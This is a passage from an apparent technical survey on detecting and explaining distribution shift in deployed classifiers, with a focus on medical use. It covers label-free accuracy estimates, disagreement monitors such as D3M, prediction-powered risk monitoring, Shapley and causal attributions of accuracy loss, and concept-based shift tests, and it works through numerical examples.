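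Reweighting assumes pure covariate shift and requires the reference data to contain every kind of input that now occurs. Its estimates also become very noisy when the weights are large, because a reference sample of n inputs has an effective size of about n divided by the average squared weight. In the age example the average squared weight is 2, so 1,000 reference patients have an effective size of about 500. If older patients had made up only 1% of the reference data, their weight would have been 60 and the effective size about 28.

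Like the label-free monitors discussed earlier, none of these methods can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### How good the estimates are

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets. Most methods produce a score rather than an estimate of accuracy, so the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the scores ranked the models by true accuracy on each test set. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. They called a method effective on a test set if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows results for two of the methods above and the number of effective methods out of ten.

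| Test set | What changed | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | The same, at the highest severity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| DomainNet | Artistic style | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
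| Camelyon17 | Hospital that made the tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Sex of the people pictured | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | X-rays of ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods work best on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers used most often to test them, but only two methods were effective on the corrupted images of TinyImageNet-C. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 test sets and thresholded confidence on 19, more than most of the others. But there were only eight test sets on which at least half of the ten methods were effective. On both medical test sets in the table, a hospital that picked the model with the best agreement score would have tended to pick a poor one.

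Yu and colleagues suspect that models are overconfident when they have learned a misleading shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of faces, the models learn to recognize blond hair from photographs in which most blond people are women, and then confidently label blond men as not blond. When they looked at one class at a time in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where no such shortcut existed, thresholded confidence had correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. They attribute the good results on NICO++ to its shifts, which change the inputs a great deal but change the relation between input and label very little.

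A high rank correlation between estimated and actual accuracy helps someone choose among models for a known new dataset. But the ranking would still be perfect if every estimate were ten percentage points too high, so it is less useful to a hospital that is monitoring one model and needs to know whether its accuracy has fallen below a limit.

### Monitoring disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, skip the estimate and test directly for harm. Their monitor, D3M, checks whether other classifiers that fit the training data equally well would often give different answers on the new data. If so, the training data do not determine the right answers, and there is little reason to trust the deployed classifier's.

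The developers first train a network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution over each input's logits, with a mean and a variance for every class, instead of a single set of logits. The network's prediction ȳ is the class with the highest average probability under that distribution.

They then measure how much disagreement is normal. From held-out reference data they draw a batch of m inputs. For each input, they sample K sets of logits from its distribution, divide them by a temperature τ, convert them to probabilities and draw a class at random according to those probabilities. Sample k thus gives a full list of alternative answers ŷ^(k), and its disagreement rate is

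D(k) = (1/m) Σ_i 1[ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i]

The statistic φ for the batch is the largest of the K rates. Repeating this for many batches shows how φ varies when there is no distribution shift.

After deployment, the monitor computes φ in the same way for m new inputs and raises an alarm if the result exceeds all but a share α of the reference values. For instance, if 95% of the reference batches have a φ below 16% and a new batch has a φ of 24%, the monitor raises an alarm at α = 0.05. The monitor doesn't need labels. Unlike most earlier disagreement monitors, it also doesn't need access to the training data, which a hospital may be unable to keep for privacy reasons.

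Because only the last layer varies, the sampled answers would nearly all agree with the official one without the temperature τ. A higher τ spreads the probabilities and produces more disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues report that if τ is too high, the monitor detects every harmful shift but also raises an alarm on every unchanged batch.

The main experiments used an α of 0.10 and 10, 20 or 50 new inputs per test, drawn from three collections on which classifiers are known to do worse: heart disease records from other hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (a newer set of photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes) and Camelyon17. Detectron, an earlier disagreement monitor, retrains networks to disagree with the one in use. The table shows the share of shifts each method detected.

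| Method | Heart disease, 10 inputs | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

The two disagreement monitors detected the CIFAR-10.1 shift with 50 photographs, while BBSD and the domain classifier hardly exceeded the false-alarm rate. D3M was less stable than Detectron. On the heart disease records, its detection rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs.

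All of these shifts were harmful, so a monitor that reacted to any change would have scored well. A more informative test used hospital records from general internal medicine and a model that predicts death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran the monitors on each later half-year. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods that look for any difference in the data. When they instead trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older ones, performance fell clearly and every method detected the shift.

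Nguyen and colleagues also prove results for an idealized version of D3M with two classes and no concept drift. In this setting, if the deployed classifier's error rate rises and the true labelling rule is among the classifiers considered, some classifier that fits the old data must disagree with the deployed one more on the new data, because the true rule does. Ruling out false alarms requires the reverse, that more disagreement means more errors. Their lemma proves this only if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed classifier's error rate on the old data and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs differs between P and Q. But the inputs on which two classifiers disagree form such a set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ and the condition can never hold. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts therefore comes only from the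 hospital records.

D3M probably also misses some harmful shifts. It samples the logits separately for each input, so the K lists of answers do not come from K consistent alternative classifiers, and the disagreement rate largely reflects how unsure the network is on average. A network that is confidently wrong about new inputs, as the CelebA models were about blond men, would show little disagreement.

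### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Many hospitals could label a few cases a week, even if they couldn't label them all. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use such labels to correct a much larger number of predicted ones. An auxiliary model, which can be a stronger classifier or even the monitored one, supplies a predicted label ỹ for every input. Let ℓ be the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, in which case the average loss, or risk, is the error rate. With n labelled inputs x_i and N unlabelled inputs x̃_j at time t, the estimated risk is

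R̂_t = (η/N) Σ_j ℓ(f(x̃_j), ỹ_j) + (1/n) Σ_i [ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) − η ℓ(f(x_i), ỹ_i)]

The first sum is the error rate according to the predicted labels. The second uses the true labels to measure the error in the predicted ones. The constant η sets how much the estimate relies on the predicted labels, and when η = 0 it uses only the labelled data.

Suppose the classifier's predictions differ from the auxiliary model's labels on 12% of 10,000 unlabelled X-rays. On 200 labelled X-rays, they differ from the doctors' labels 15% of the time and from the auxiliary model's labels 11% of the time. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12% + 15% − 11% = 16%.

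The estimate is right on average however bad the auxiliary model is, because the two terms with predicted labels have the same expected value and cancel. A good auxiliary model makes the estimate more precise. If the classifier is wrong on 15% of inputs, the auxiliary model marks it wrong on 12%, and the two sets overlap on 10%, then with plenty of unlabelled data 100 labels give about the same precision as 185 labels used alone. An auxiliary model that guesses would add noise, so Zhang and colleagues choose η from earlier data, which pushes it towards 0 when the predictions are uninformative.

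The cancellation works only if the labelled inputs are a random sample of the current ones. Kore and colleagues describe how a fixed sampling plan can go wrong. Suppose a classifier errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital labels 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. The sample gives an error rate of about 9%. If the patients become 90% women, the true error rate rises to about 19%, but the sample still gives 9%.

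To decide on an alarm, the monitor averages R̂_t over all the steps so far and subtracts a margin to get a lower bound L_t on the average risk. It also computes an upper bound U_0 on the risk in the reference data, and raises an alarm when

L_t > U_0 + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the largest increase that users will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs, is at most δ_S + δ_T, the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. The proof needs no assumption about the type of shift or the quality of the auxiliary model, so it covers concept drift too. It does require independent inputs, at least one true label at every step, and an η chosen only from past data.

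In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the allowed chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is high for a hospital. The researchers monitored an image classifier while adding more and more noise to the photographs, and its average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the labelled inputs at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the experiment. The researchers also monitored a language model that answered questions, with harder questions starting at step 200. Its risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with predicted labels and 530 without. In runs without harm, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target.

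Predicted labels therefore saved about 40 true labels in the image experiment and 30 in the other, shortening the delay after the limit was crossed by 20% and 12%. A stronger auxiliary model helped more. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the labeller and η adapted to the data, the alarm for the language model came at step 450 on average, compared with 509 for a small open model. Part of the benefit is lost because the estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, so the margin has to allow for a wider range.

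A larger delay comes from averaging over the whole history. Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate for 1,000 steps, then jumps to 20%, and users tolerate an increase of 5 points. The average since the start passes 15% only after another 1,000 steps, so even unlimited labels could not justify an earlier alarm. A hospital could shorten this delay by restarting the average every month, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

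## Attributing a performance drop to kinds of shift and to input features

A batch of new labels can show that a classifier's accuracy has fallen, but the right fix depends on the cause. If the inputs now include more cases of a kind the classifier has always handled poorly, extra training on old examples of that kind may be enough. If the correct labels for the same inputs have changed, the classifier needs new examples because the old ones are misleading. Several methods divide the drop in accuracy between these two causes, and some also identify the input features involved.

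### Splitting one drop in two

Suppose 80% of a classifier's inputs used to be easy cases, which it got right 95% of the time, and 20% were hard cases, which it got right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.900. Now half the inputs are hard and accuracy on them has dropped to 60%, while accuracy on easy cases is still 95%. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, a loss of 0.125.

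To find the part due to the new mix, we can change the mix and keep the old accuracies. That gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825, so the mix accounts for 0.075 and the lower accuracy on hard cases for the other 0.050. But we could just as well change the accuracies first. Then the intermediate figure is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.880, and the split is quite different:

| Order | Loss from the new mix | Loss from lower accuracy on hard cases |
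|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| Accuracies first | 0.105 | 0.020 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 0.090 | 0.035 |

The two orders assign 0.030 of the loss to different causes. The share of hard cases rose by 30 percentage points and the classifier's error rate on them rose by 10 points, so this part of the loss exists only because both changed. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. Here it gives half of the 0.030 to each cause. This is a fair convention, but nothing in the data supports it over assigning the whole 0.030 to either cause.

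The 0.825 figure requires no new labels because it comes from reweighting the labelled reference data, as in the density-ratio estimate of accuracy described earlier. Measuring the fall from 70% to 60% on hard cases does require new labels. If the old accuracy is well measured, detecting that fall four times out of five takes about 170 labelled hard cases, or about 340 labels on a random sample of the new inputs.

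The split also depends on how finely we sort the inputs. Suppose there are two kinds of hard cases, with accuracies of 80% and 60%. They used to be equally common, but now only the second kind occurs. Accuracy on hard cases falls from 70% to 60% even though no case has become harder, so the whole loss of 0.125 comes from the change in the mix of inputs.

### Comparing the old and new data on shared inputs

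Real inputs do not come sorted into easy and hard, and some new inputs may have no counterpart in the old data. Nobody can then measure how the classifier would have done on them before the change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the question by comparing the two periods only on inputs that are reasonably common in both. They define a shared distribution with density

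s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is small wherever either p(x) or q(x) is small. The loss then splits into three steps: from source inputs to shared inputs under the old relation of label to input, from the old relation to the new one on the shared inputs, and from shared inputs to target inputs under the new relation.

In the example, the shared distribution has 68% easy cases and 32% hard ones. Accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.871, then to 0.839 and finally to 0.775, so the three steps lower it by 0.029, 0.032 and 0.064. The first and third drops, both due to changes in the inputs, add up to 0.093, close to the Shapley figure of 0.090.

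Each step points to a different repair. A large first step means the target data contain more of the inputs the classifier already did badly on, so reweighting the old training data may help. A large second step calls for new labels or extra input variables. A large third step means the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, which calls for collecting examples of them.

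Cai and colleagues estimate the steps with a domain classifier. With equal numbers of old and new inputs, an old example gets a weight proportional to the probability that it is new, and a new example gets a weight proportional to the probability that it is old. Examples that the classifier confidently assigns to their own period therefore count for little. These weights cannot exceed 1 before rescaling, so no single example can dominate the estimate as it can with the ratio q(x)/p(x). The method needs only enough labels from both periods to evaluate a model, which is far fewer than training one would take.

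Cai and colleagues trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed a substantial part of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and employment. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so two people with the same recorded details had different chances of employment in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. With education included, the difference between the states becomes a change in the inputs. A large loss attributed to a changed relation can therefore mean true concept drift or a missing variable, and someone who knows the field has to work out which.

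Two more tests used training data with too many young people. When nobody in the training data was over 25, accuracy on the general population was 66%, and most of the loss was in the third step. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included people over 25 but too few of them, the first step was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

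The decomposition can use a network's features instead of the raw inputs. On satellite images, this explained why domain-adversarial training did not improve final accuracy. This method trains a network to produce features that look the same for old and new images, so that its accuracy might carry over. It reduced the accuracy lost to changed features, but the relation between features and labels changed much more than in an ordinarily trained network.

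### Attribution through a causal graph

A two-way or three-way split cannot identify which of thirty variables caused the drop. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop among the mechanisms that produce the data, where a mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. Someone must first draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If age affects blood pressure and both affect survival, the mechanisms are p(age), p(blood pressure | age) and p(survival | age, blood pressure).

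The method then calculates a Shapley value for each mechanism. For every subset of mechanisms, it reweights the source data to estimate the model's loss if only those mechanisms had changed. A mechanism's Shapley value is the average effect on the loss of adding it to these subsets. Three mechanisms have 8 subsets and twenty have about a million, so larger graphs require approximations.

The result of this calculation depends on the causal graph. Adapting an example from Zhang and colleagues, suppose a disease's severity y causes a laboratory reading x, which equals the severity plus random error. Severity and error each have a variance of 1, and a model predicts the severity as half the reading. If the average severity rises from 1 to 3, the model's mean squared error rises from 0.75 to 2.75.

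If the arrow runs from severity to reading, the whole increase of 2 comes from the change in severity, because readings still depend on severity as before. If the arrow is reversed, the whole increase comes from a change in how severity depends on reading. Among patients with reading x, the average severity is (x + m)/2, where m is the average severity over all patients. The model's prediction of x/2 is too low by m/2 at every reading, so the change in readings alone adds nothing to the increase. The same data can therefore be attributed to label shift or to a changed p(y|x), depending on the assumed direction of the arrow. Zhang and colleagues note that the arrows generally cannot be learned from observational data alone.

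Their method also requires labelled samples from both the source and the target, a graph that includes every relevant variable, observations of all those variables, and target data that contain nothing impossible under the source.

The method was tested on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. Some older patients were removed from the Midwestern data to create a known cause of shift. The Brier score worsened by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that (29.5%) to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data improved the score in the South by 10.8% and cut the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This beat retraining on the 250 Southern patients, alone or merged with the old data. The age result confirms that the method can detect a shift introduced on purpose, but there is no known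 answer for checking how it divided the other 70%.

A second case used Camelyon17, the tissue slides from several hospitals. The graph had only two variables, image and label, with an arrow from image to label because pathologists assign the labels by looking at the slides. Zhang and colleagues found that most of each accuracy drop between hospitals came from changes in the images. They could not identify what had changed in the images because the graph treated the whole image as one variable.

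Causal graphs can also suggest what to do about a change in the data. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) looks for the variables that someone would have to control to restore the old distribution. For example, if a sprinkler's timer changes, the ground is wet at different hours. A method that only looks for differences may pick out the wet ground, but drying the ground would not reset the timer. Komnick and colleagues prove that, given a correct graph, any such set of variables must include every variable that changes directly with time. In practice they recover the graph from the data with a standard algorithm, which works only under strong assumptions, such as that all relevant variables have been measured.

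### Finding the people who lose the most

An average can hide a large performance drop in a subgroup. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), therefore looks for affected subgroups before it looks for causes.

The user first chooses the smallest subgroup worth worrying about and the largest loss τ that is tolerable. Let Z_P(x) and Z_Q(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old and new relations. The increase in loss within a subgroup A is

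(E_Q[Z_P | A] − E_P[Z_P | A]) + E_Q[Z_Q − Z_P | A]

This applies the mix-first split from the opening example within the subgroup. One test checks whether any large enough subgroup loses more than τ through the first term, the changed inputs. Another test does the same for the changed relation.

There are too many possible subgroups to try one by one, so the method divides the labelled data in two. It trains models of the loss on the first part and uses them to propose a subgroup. For a changed relation, the subgroup is the set of inputs where the predicted increase in loss exceeds τ. The method then tests the subgroup on the second part, so a pattern that arose by chance in the first part should not pass.

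If either test succeeds, a second stage tests possible explanations. For example, to test whether age explains a loss from changed inputs, it gives age its new distribution, keeps everything else as it was for people of each age, and checks whether this reproduces the loss in every subgroup. If a significant loss remains unexplained, the test rules out age. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, this does not need a full causal graph, because each candidate explanation is a hypothesis that can be rejected using the data.

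In simulations with 8,000 cases from each of the two datasets being compared, SHIFT detected a changed relation between inputs and labels in a small subgroup in 56% of runs, while two kernel-based tests detected it in 26% and 6%. SHIFT detected a change in the inputs in 94% of runs, compared with 46% for the best alternative. These tests can therefore easily miss a harmful change, even with thousands of labels.

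The first real case was a network that predicts whether people have public health insurance, trained on 3,166 census records from Nebraska and tested on 12,000 from Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. Of five groups of variables, demographic ones could explain the losses from both causes. The researchers then compared retraining for everyone on all 34 variables with a targeted update, which changed the model only for the affected subgroup and only through the demographic variables:

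| Model | AUROC, everyone | AUROC, subgroup where the original did much worse | AUROC, subgroup harmed by full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 | 0.590 | – |
| Retrained for everyone | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Targeted update | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

The targeted update did best in every column, but its advantage is uncertain. Its overall 95% interval, 0.728 to 0.768, overlaps the interval for full retraining, 0.710 to 0.750. The intervals for the last column are wider.

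The second case is more convincing because it identified a cause that the researchers could check. A model that predicts unplanned readmission lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor or uninsured patients. The loss was 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients. If that subgroup was equally common at both hospitals, it accounts for the entire average loss. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of shift, which suggests that its definition had changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. Once they corrected this, the test for harm from changed inputs was no longer significant.

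### Explaining a change in predictions without labels

All these methods divide up a loss, so they need labels to measure it. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) instead divides up a change in the model's average prediction, which can be measured without labels. Its method could therefore be applied to a disease detector whose flag rate has risen from 18% to 34%.

The method uses decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. In an invented example, a tree splits patients by whether they are over 65, then splits the older patients by whether they have a fever. It predicts a 10% chance of disease for younger patients, 20% for older patients without a fever and 60% for older patients with one. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, and the share of older patients who have a fever rises from 25% to 50%, the average prediction rises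 from 14% to 25%.

If age changes first, it adds 6 points and fever then adds 5. If fever changes first, it adds 2 points and age then adds 9. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 7.5 points for age and 3.5 for fever. Bewley and colleagues use conditional shares, such as the share of older patients who have a fever, because each can change on its own. The share of all patients who are both older and feverish can't change unless another share does, since the shares of all the combinations must add up to 1.

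For a single tree, these shares explain the whole change. A random forest averages many trees, so the shares from one tree leave part of the change unexplained, and ShapShift picks the tree that leaves the least. For a neural network, ShapShift grows a new tree designed to leave little unexplained. On one diabetes dataset, such a tree left 8.1% of the change unexplained, compared with 73% for a tree grown in the usual way to imitate the network.

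In a test on breast cancer records, the average rate of malignancy predicted by a forest of 100 decision trees was 25.3 points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. The best tree left 0.4% of this drop unexplained, and the worst left 31.2%. In the best tree, a larger share of cases with a value of 2 or less for "normal nucleoli", a feature of the cell nucleus, accounted for most of the drop. Across 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, Bewley and colleagues report that less than 6% of the change remained unexplained on average.

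Even when the remainder is small, another tree may account for the change almost as well with different questions. The explanation also covers only the predictions, so it does not show whether they are still correct.

### Monitoring feature attributions

A monitor can also track how the model uses its inputs. A feature attribution measures how much an input feature moved a particular prediction away from the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley attribution of feature i is a_i(x_i − μ_i), where a_i is the feature's coefficient and μ_i its average. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute these attributions for reference inputs and new inputs, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the second classifier's AUROC is about 0.5, the model is using its inputs as before. If the AUROC is higher, the second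 classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions have changed.

Attributions filter out changes that cannot affect the model. When the researchers shifted a feature unrelated to the outcome, a KS test on that feature detected the shift, but the attributions and predictions showed no significant change. Attributions can also reveal changes that feature-by-feature tests miss. With 50,000 samples, the researchers introduced a correlation of 0.2 between two features whose product the model had learned. KS tests on each feature gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while KS tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

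In a third example, a model adds two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and then the features swap ranges. The sums have the same distribution as before, so a test on predictions detects no change, but the attributions clearly differ. The outcome is still the sum of the two features, so the model is as accurate as before, and an alarm based on the attributions would not indicate a drop in performance.

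Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census records from California to predict whether a person's commute was longer than 20 minutes. Among the states and territories they tested for 2018, attributions differed most in Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to that difference.

Like other label-free monitors, one that tracks feature attributions cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because attributions are computed without the true label. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) illustrates this with two features that swap their effects on the outcome. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome changes from 3x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + 3x₂. The old model still computes attributions of 3x₁ and x₂, but its mean squared error rises from about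 0 to 8, compared with 10 for always predicting the average outcome.

If new labels are available, a model fitted to them has attributions of x₁ and 3x₂, and comparing the two models shows that the features' coefficients have swapped. The distributions of the inputs, the outcomes and each model's predictions are unchanged, so tests on any one of these would not detect the swap.

Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, also compare the models before and after retraining. For each cluster of similar inputs, they find the smallest common change that would flip the model's answer and track how that change evolves. They combine this with changes in the data and disagreement between the two models. In one case, a cluster of one class disappeared but the models hardly disagreed, which points to a change in the inputs rather than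 relabelling. They tested the approach only on synthetic data with known causes of drift.

### Whether explanations stay faithful

An explanation can go out of date. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied a fraud detector trained on the first 60% of a large set of card transactions, with the rest divided into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly, but tests that used the fraud labels found no evidence of concept drift.

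The detector was an Isolation Forest, which treats a transaction as suspicious if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the others. The explanation method credits each feature according to how much its splits shrink the group containing the transaction. To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five most important features with their medians from the training data and recorded how much the detector's score changed. If those features drive the decision, the change should be large.

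For the original detector, the average change fell from 3.49% in the first window to 3.17% in the last, a decline of 9.1%. The ranking of features barely moved, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows, so a check on the stability of the ranking would not have detected the decline. Some of the decline may have occurred because the top five features' share of total importance fell from about 18% to 17% over the same period, rather than because the explanations became less faithful. With a lower share, replacing five features would matter less even if every explanation were accurate.

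When Ozechi used the original detector's explanations to choose which features to replace in a retrained detector, the score changed 72% to 77% as much as it did with fresh explanations. That was still at least 13 times the effect of replacing random features, and the gap between old and fresh explanations did not widen with time. Old explanations therefore remain a rough guide, but anyone who must justify a current decision should generate new ones after each update. The study covers a single dataset, detector and explanation method, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

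### Features without names

The successful cases above used tables in which every column had a meaning, so when SHIFT singled out emergency department visits, the researchers knew which extraction code to examine. Pixels in an image have no such fixed meaning. The same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and background in the next, so a radiologist learns nothing from being told that pixel 5,000 has become brighter.

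A network's features have no names, so Cai and colleagues could measure how much of the performance loss on satellite images came from changed features but could not describe the change in words. When the SHIFT researchers applied their method to online comments, each represented by 768 numbers, the first stage detected losses of accuracy. The second stage identifies the variables responsible, but they note that it requires someone to specify meaningful properties beforehand. Bewley and colleagues likewise suggest applying ShapShift to images through visual concepts. Any error in measuring those concepts would carry over into the attribution, because the method treats the measurements as correct.

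## Explaining a shift through human-understandable concepts

Putting a change in images into words takes a program that turns pixels into properties people can name. A concept bottleneck model does this as part of its ordinary work. It is a classifier that predicts in two steps, first a list of concepts from the image and then the class from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A concept bottleneck model for pneumonia might estimate whether an X-ray shows a cloudy patch and whether it shows fluid around the lung, then make the diagnosis from those two estimates alone. To train one, developers need examples labeled with the concepts as well as the class. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and more robust to covariate shift when they had learned the right concepts.

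Because the predicted class depends only on the concepts, a person can correct a wrong concept and get a new prediction. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), where the bottleneck is a written caption, tested this on the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset. Adding one typical concept of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on photographs of flowers. Picking that concept required knowing the correct class, so accuracy may improve less when a radiologist corrects concepts without knowing the diagnosis.

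### Testing each concept for change

Explaining a shift requires only the first step, the concept predictor g. *Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) runs g on the reference images and on a window of recent ones, then applies a two-sample test to each concept. The method, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection (CBSD), raises an alarm if at least one concept has changed significantly. It is the window test of Rabanser and colleagues with predicted concepts in place of predicted classes. One version tests the softmax outputs for each concept, and the other applies a chi-squared test to the predicted values, such as "large" or "small".

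The method also ranks the concepts. If t_i is the test statistic for concept i, and there are k concepts, the concept shift score is

CSS_i = t_i / (t_1 + … + t_k)

so the scores add up to 1, and the concept with the highest score is the one that changed most relative to the others.

Wijaya and colleagues tested this on two collections of computer-generated images. dSprites contains white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background, in six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. The classifier had to name the shape. 3dshapes contains coloured solids that vary in size, shape and orientation, and in the colours of the object, floor and wall. Here the classifier had to identify the combination of size and shape, which gives 32 classes. The ordinary classifiers reached 100% accuracy on both datasets, while the bottleneck models reached 100% on dSprites and 91%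 on 3dshapes. The 3dshapes bottleneck model predicted every concept correctly, so its errors must have come from the logistic regression that turned concepts into classes.

The researchers then created shifts much as Rabanser and colleagues had, by adding noise, altering images and removing part of a class. They also created a new kind of shift by removing or adding images with a particular value of one concept, such as one size. They call this "concept shift", a phrase that many other papers use for concept drift, but here the correct label of each image stays the same.

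When the researchers removed part of a class, the tests on class predictions and the concept tests both worked well. When they changed the mix of sizes in dSprites, a test on the classifier's top predictions never detected the change, however many images it had, and a test on the softmax outputs detected it only in some cases with large windows. The concept tests detected it and gave "scale" the highest score. They also identified horizontal and vertical position when the researchers moved the shapes, and floor colour when the mix of floor colours in 3dshapes changed.

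The top answers could not work because dSprites contains every combination of shape and size. Removing the largest size therefore leaves squares, ellipses and hearts at a third each, and the test on shapes has no change to detect. The mix of sizes does change, from six sizes at about 17% each to five at 20% each. In a window of 100 images, that gives a chi-squared statistic of about 20 and a p-value of about 0.001, below the cut-off of 0.01 for five concepts.

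Wijaya and colleagues suggest that an ordinary classifier keeps only the information it needs to name the shape, so its outputs contain almost nothing about size. The occasional detections from softmax outputs probably came from small differences in confidence, if the network was slightly less confident about small shapes than large ones. The concept predictor, by contrast, was trained to predict size. Principal components, which are computed without the classifier, detected changes in position better than the class predictions did, but missed the removal of part of a class.

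On the 3dshapes dataset, tests on the classifier's top predictions were more sensitive to shift than tests on its softmax outputs, the opposite of what Rabanser and colleagues found with photographs. Wijaya and colleagues attribute this to the 32 classes differing so little that many softmax values fall near the boundary between two classes.

### What the score cannot measure

A concept's score is its share of the total KS statistic across concepts, so it is meaningful only after a significant test. Suppose the KS statistics for five concepts are 0.60 for size and 0.05 for each of the others. The score for size is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If all five statistics are a tenth as large, the score is 0.06/0.08, which is also 0.75. But in a window of 100 images, the corrected test's threshold is about 0.16, so a statistic of 0.60 is strong evidence of a shift and one of 0.06 is well within chance. Users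 therefore need to see the raw statistic beside the score.

A concept's score also depends on how much the other concepts shift. If a second concept shifts as much as size, so that two statistics are 0.60 and three are 0.05, the score for size falls from 0.75 to 0.44, even though size has shifted by the same amount as before.

The comparison is worse with chi-squared statistics, because they tend to be larger for concepts with more values. Without any shift, the average statistic is about one less than the number of values (2 for shape, 5 for size, 39 for rotation and 31 for each position), so rotation would typically get 36% of the total. A statistic of 20 for shape would be strong evidence of a change (a p-value of about 0.00005), but shape would still rank behind rotation and both positions. Ranking by p-value would avoid this. The published rankings were right on dSprites, presumably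 because the shifts were large enough to outweigh the bias. On 3dshapes, Wijaya and colleagues were surprised to find size affected much more than shape, although the classes depend on both. This may be because there are eight sizes and only four shapes. If one of the 32 classes disappears, that difference alone makes the chi-squared statistic for size 7/3 times the one for shape.

The score does not measure harm to the classifier's accuracy either. In the dSprites experiment, the classifier named the shape correctly at every size, so changing the mix of sizes could not lower its accuracy. The concept tests correctly detected a change in the images that did not affect the class predictions.

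### When the concept predictor is wrong

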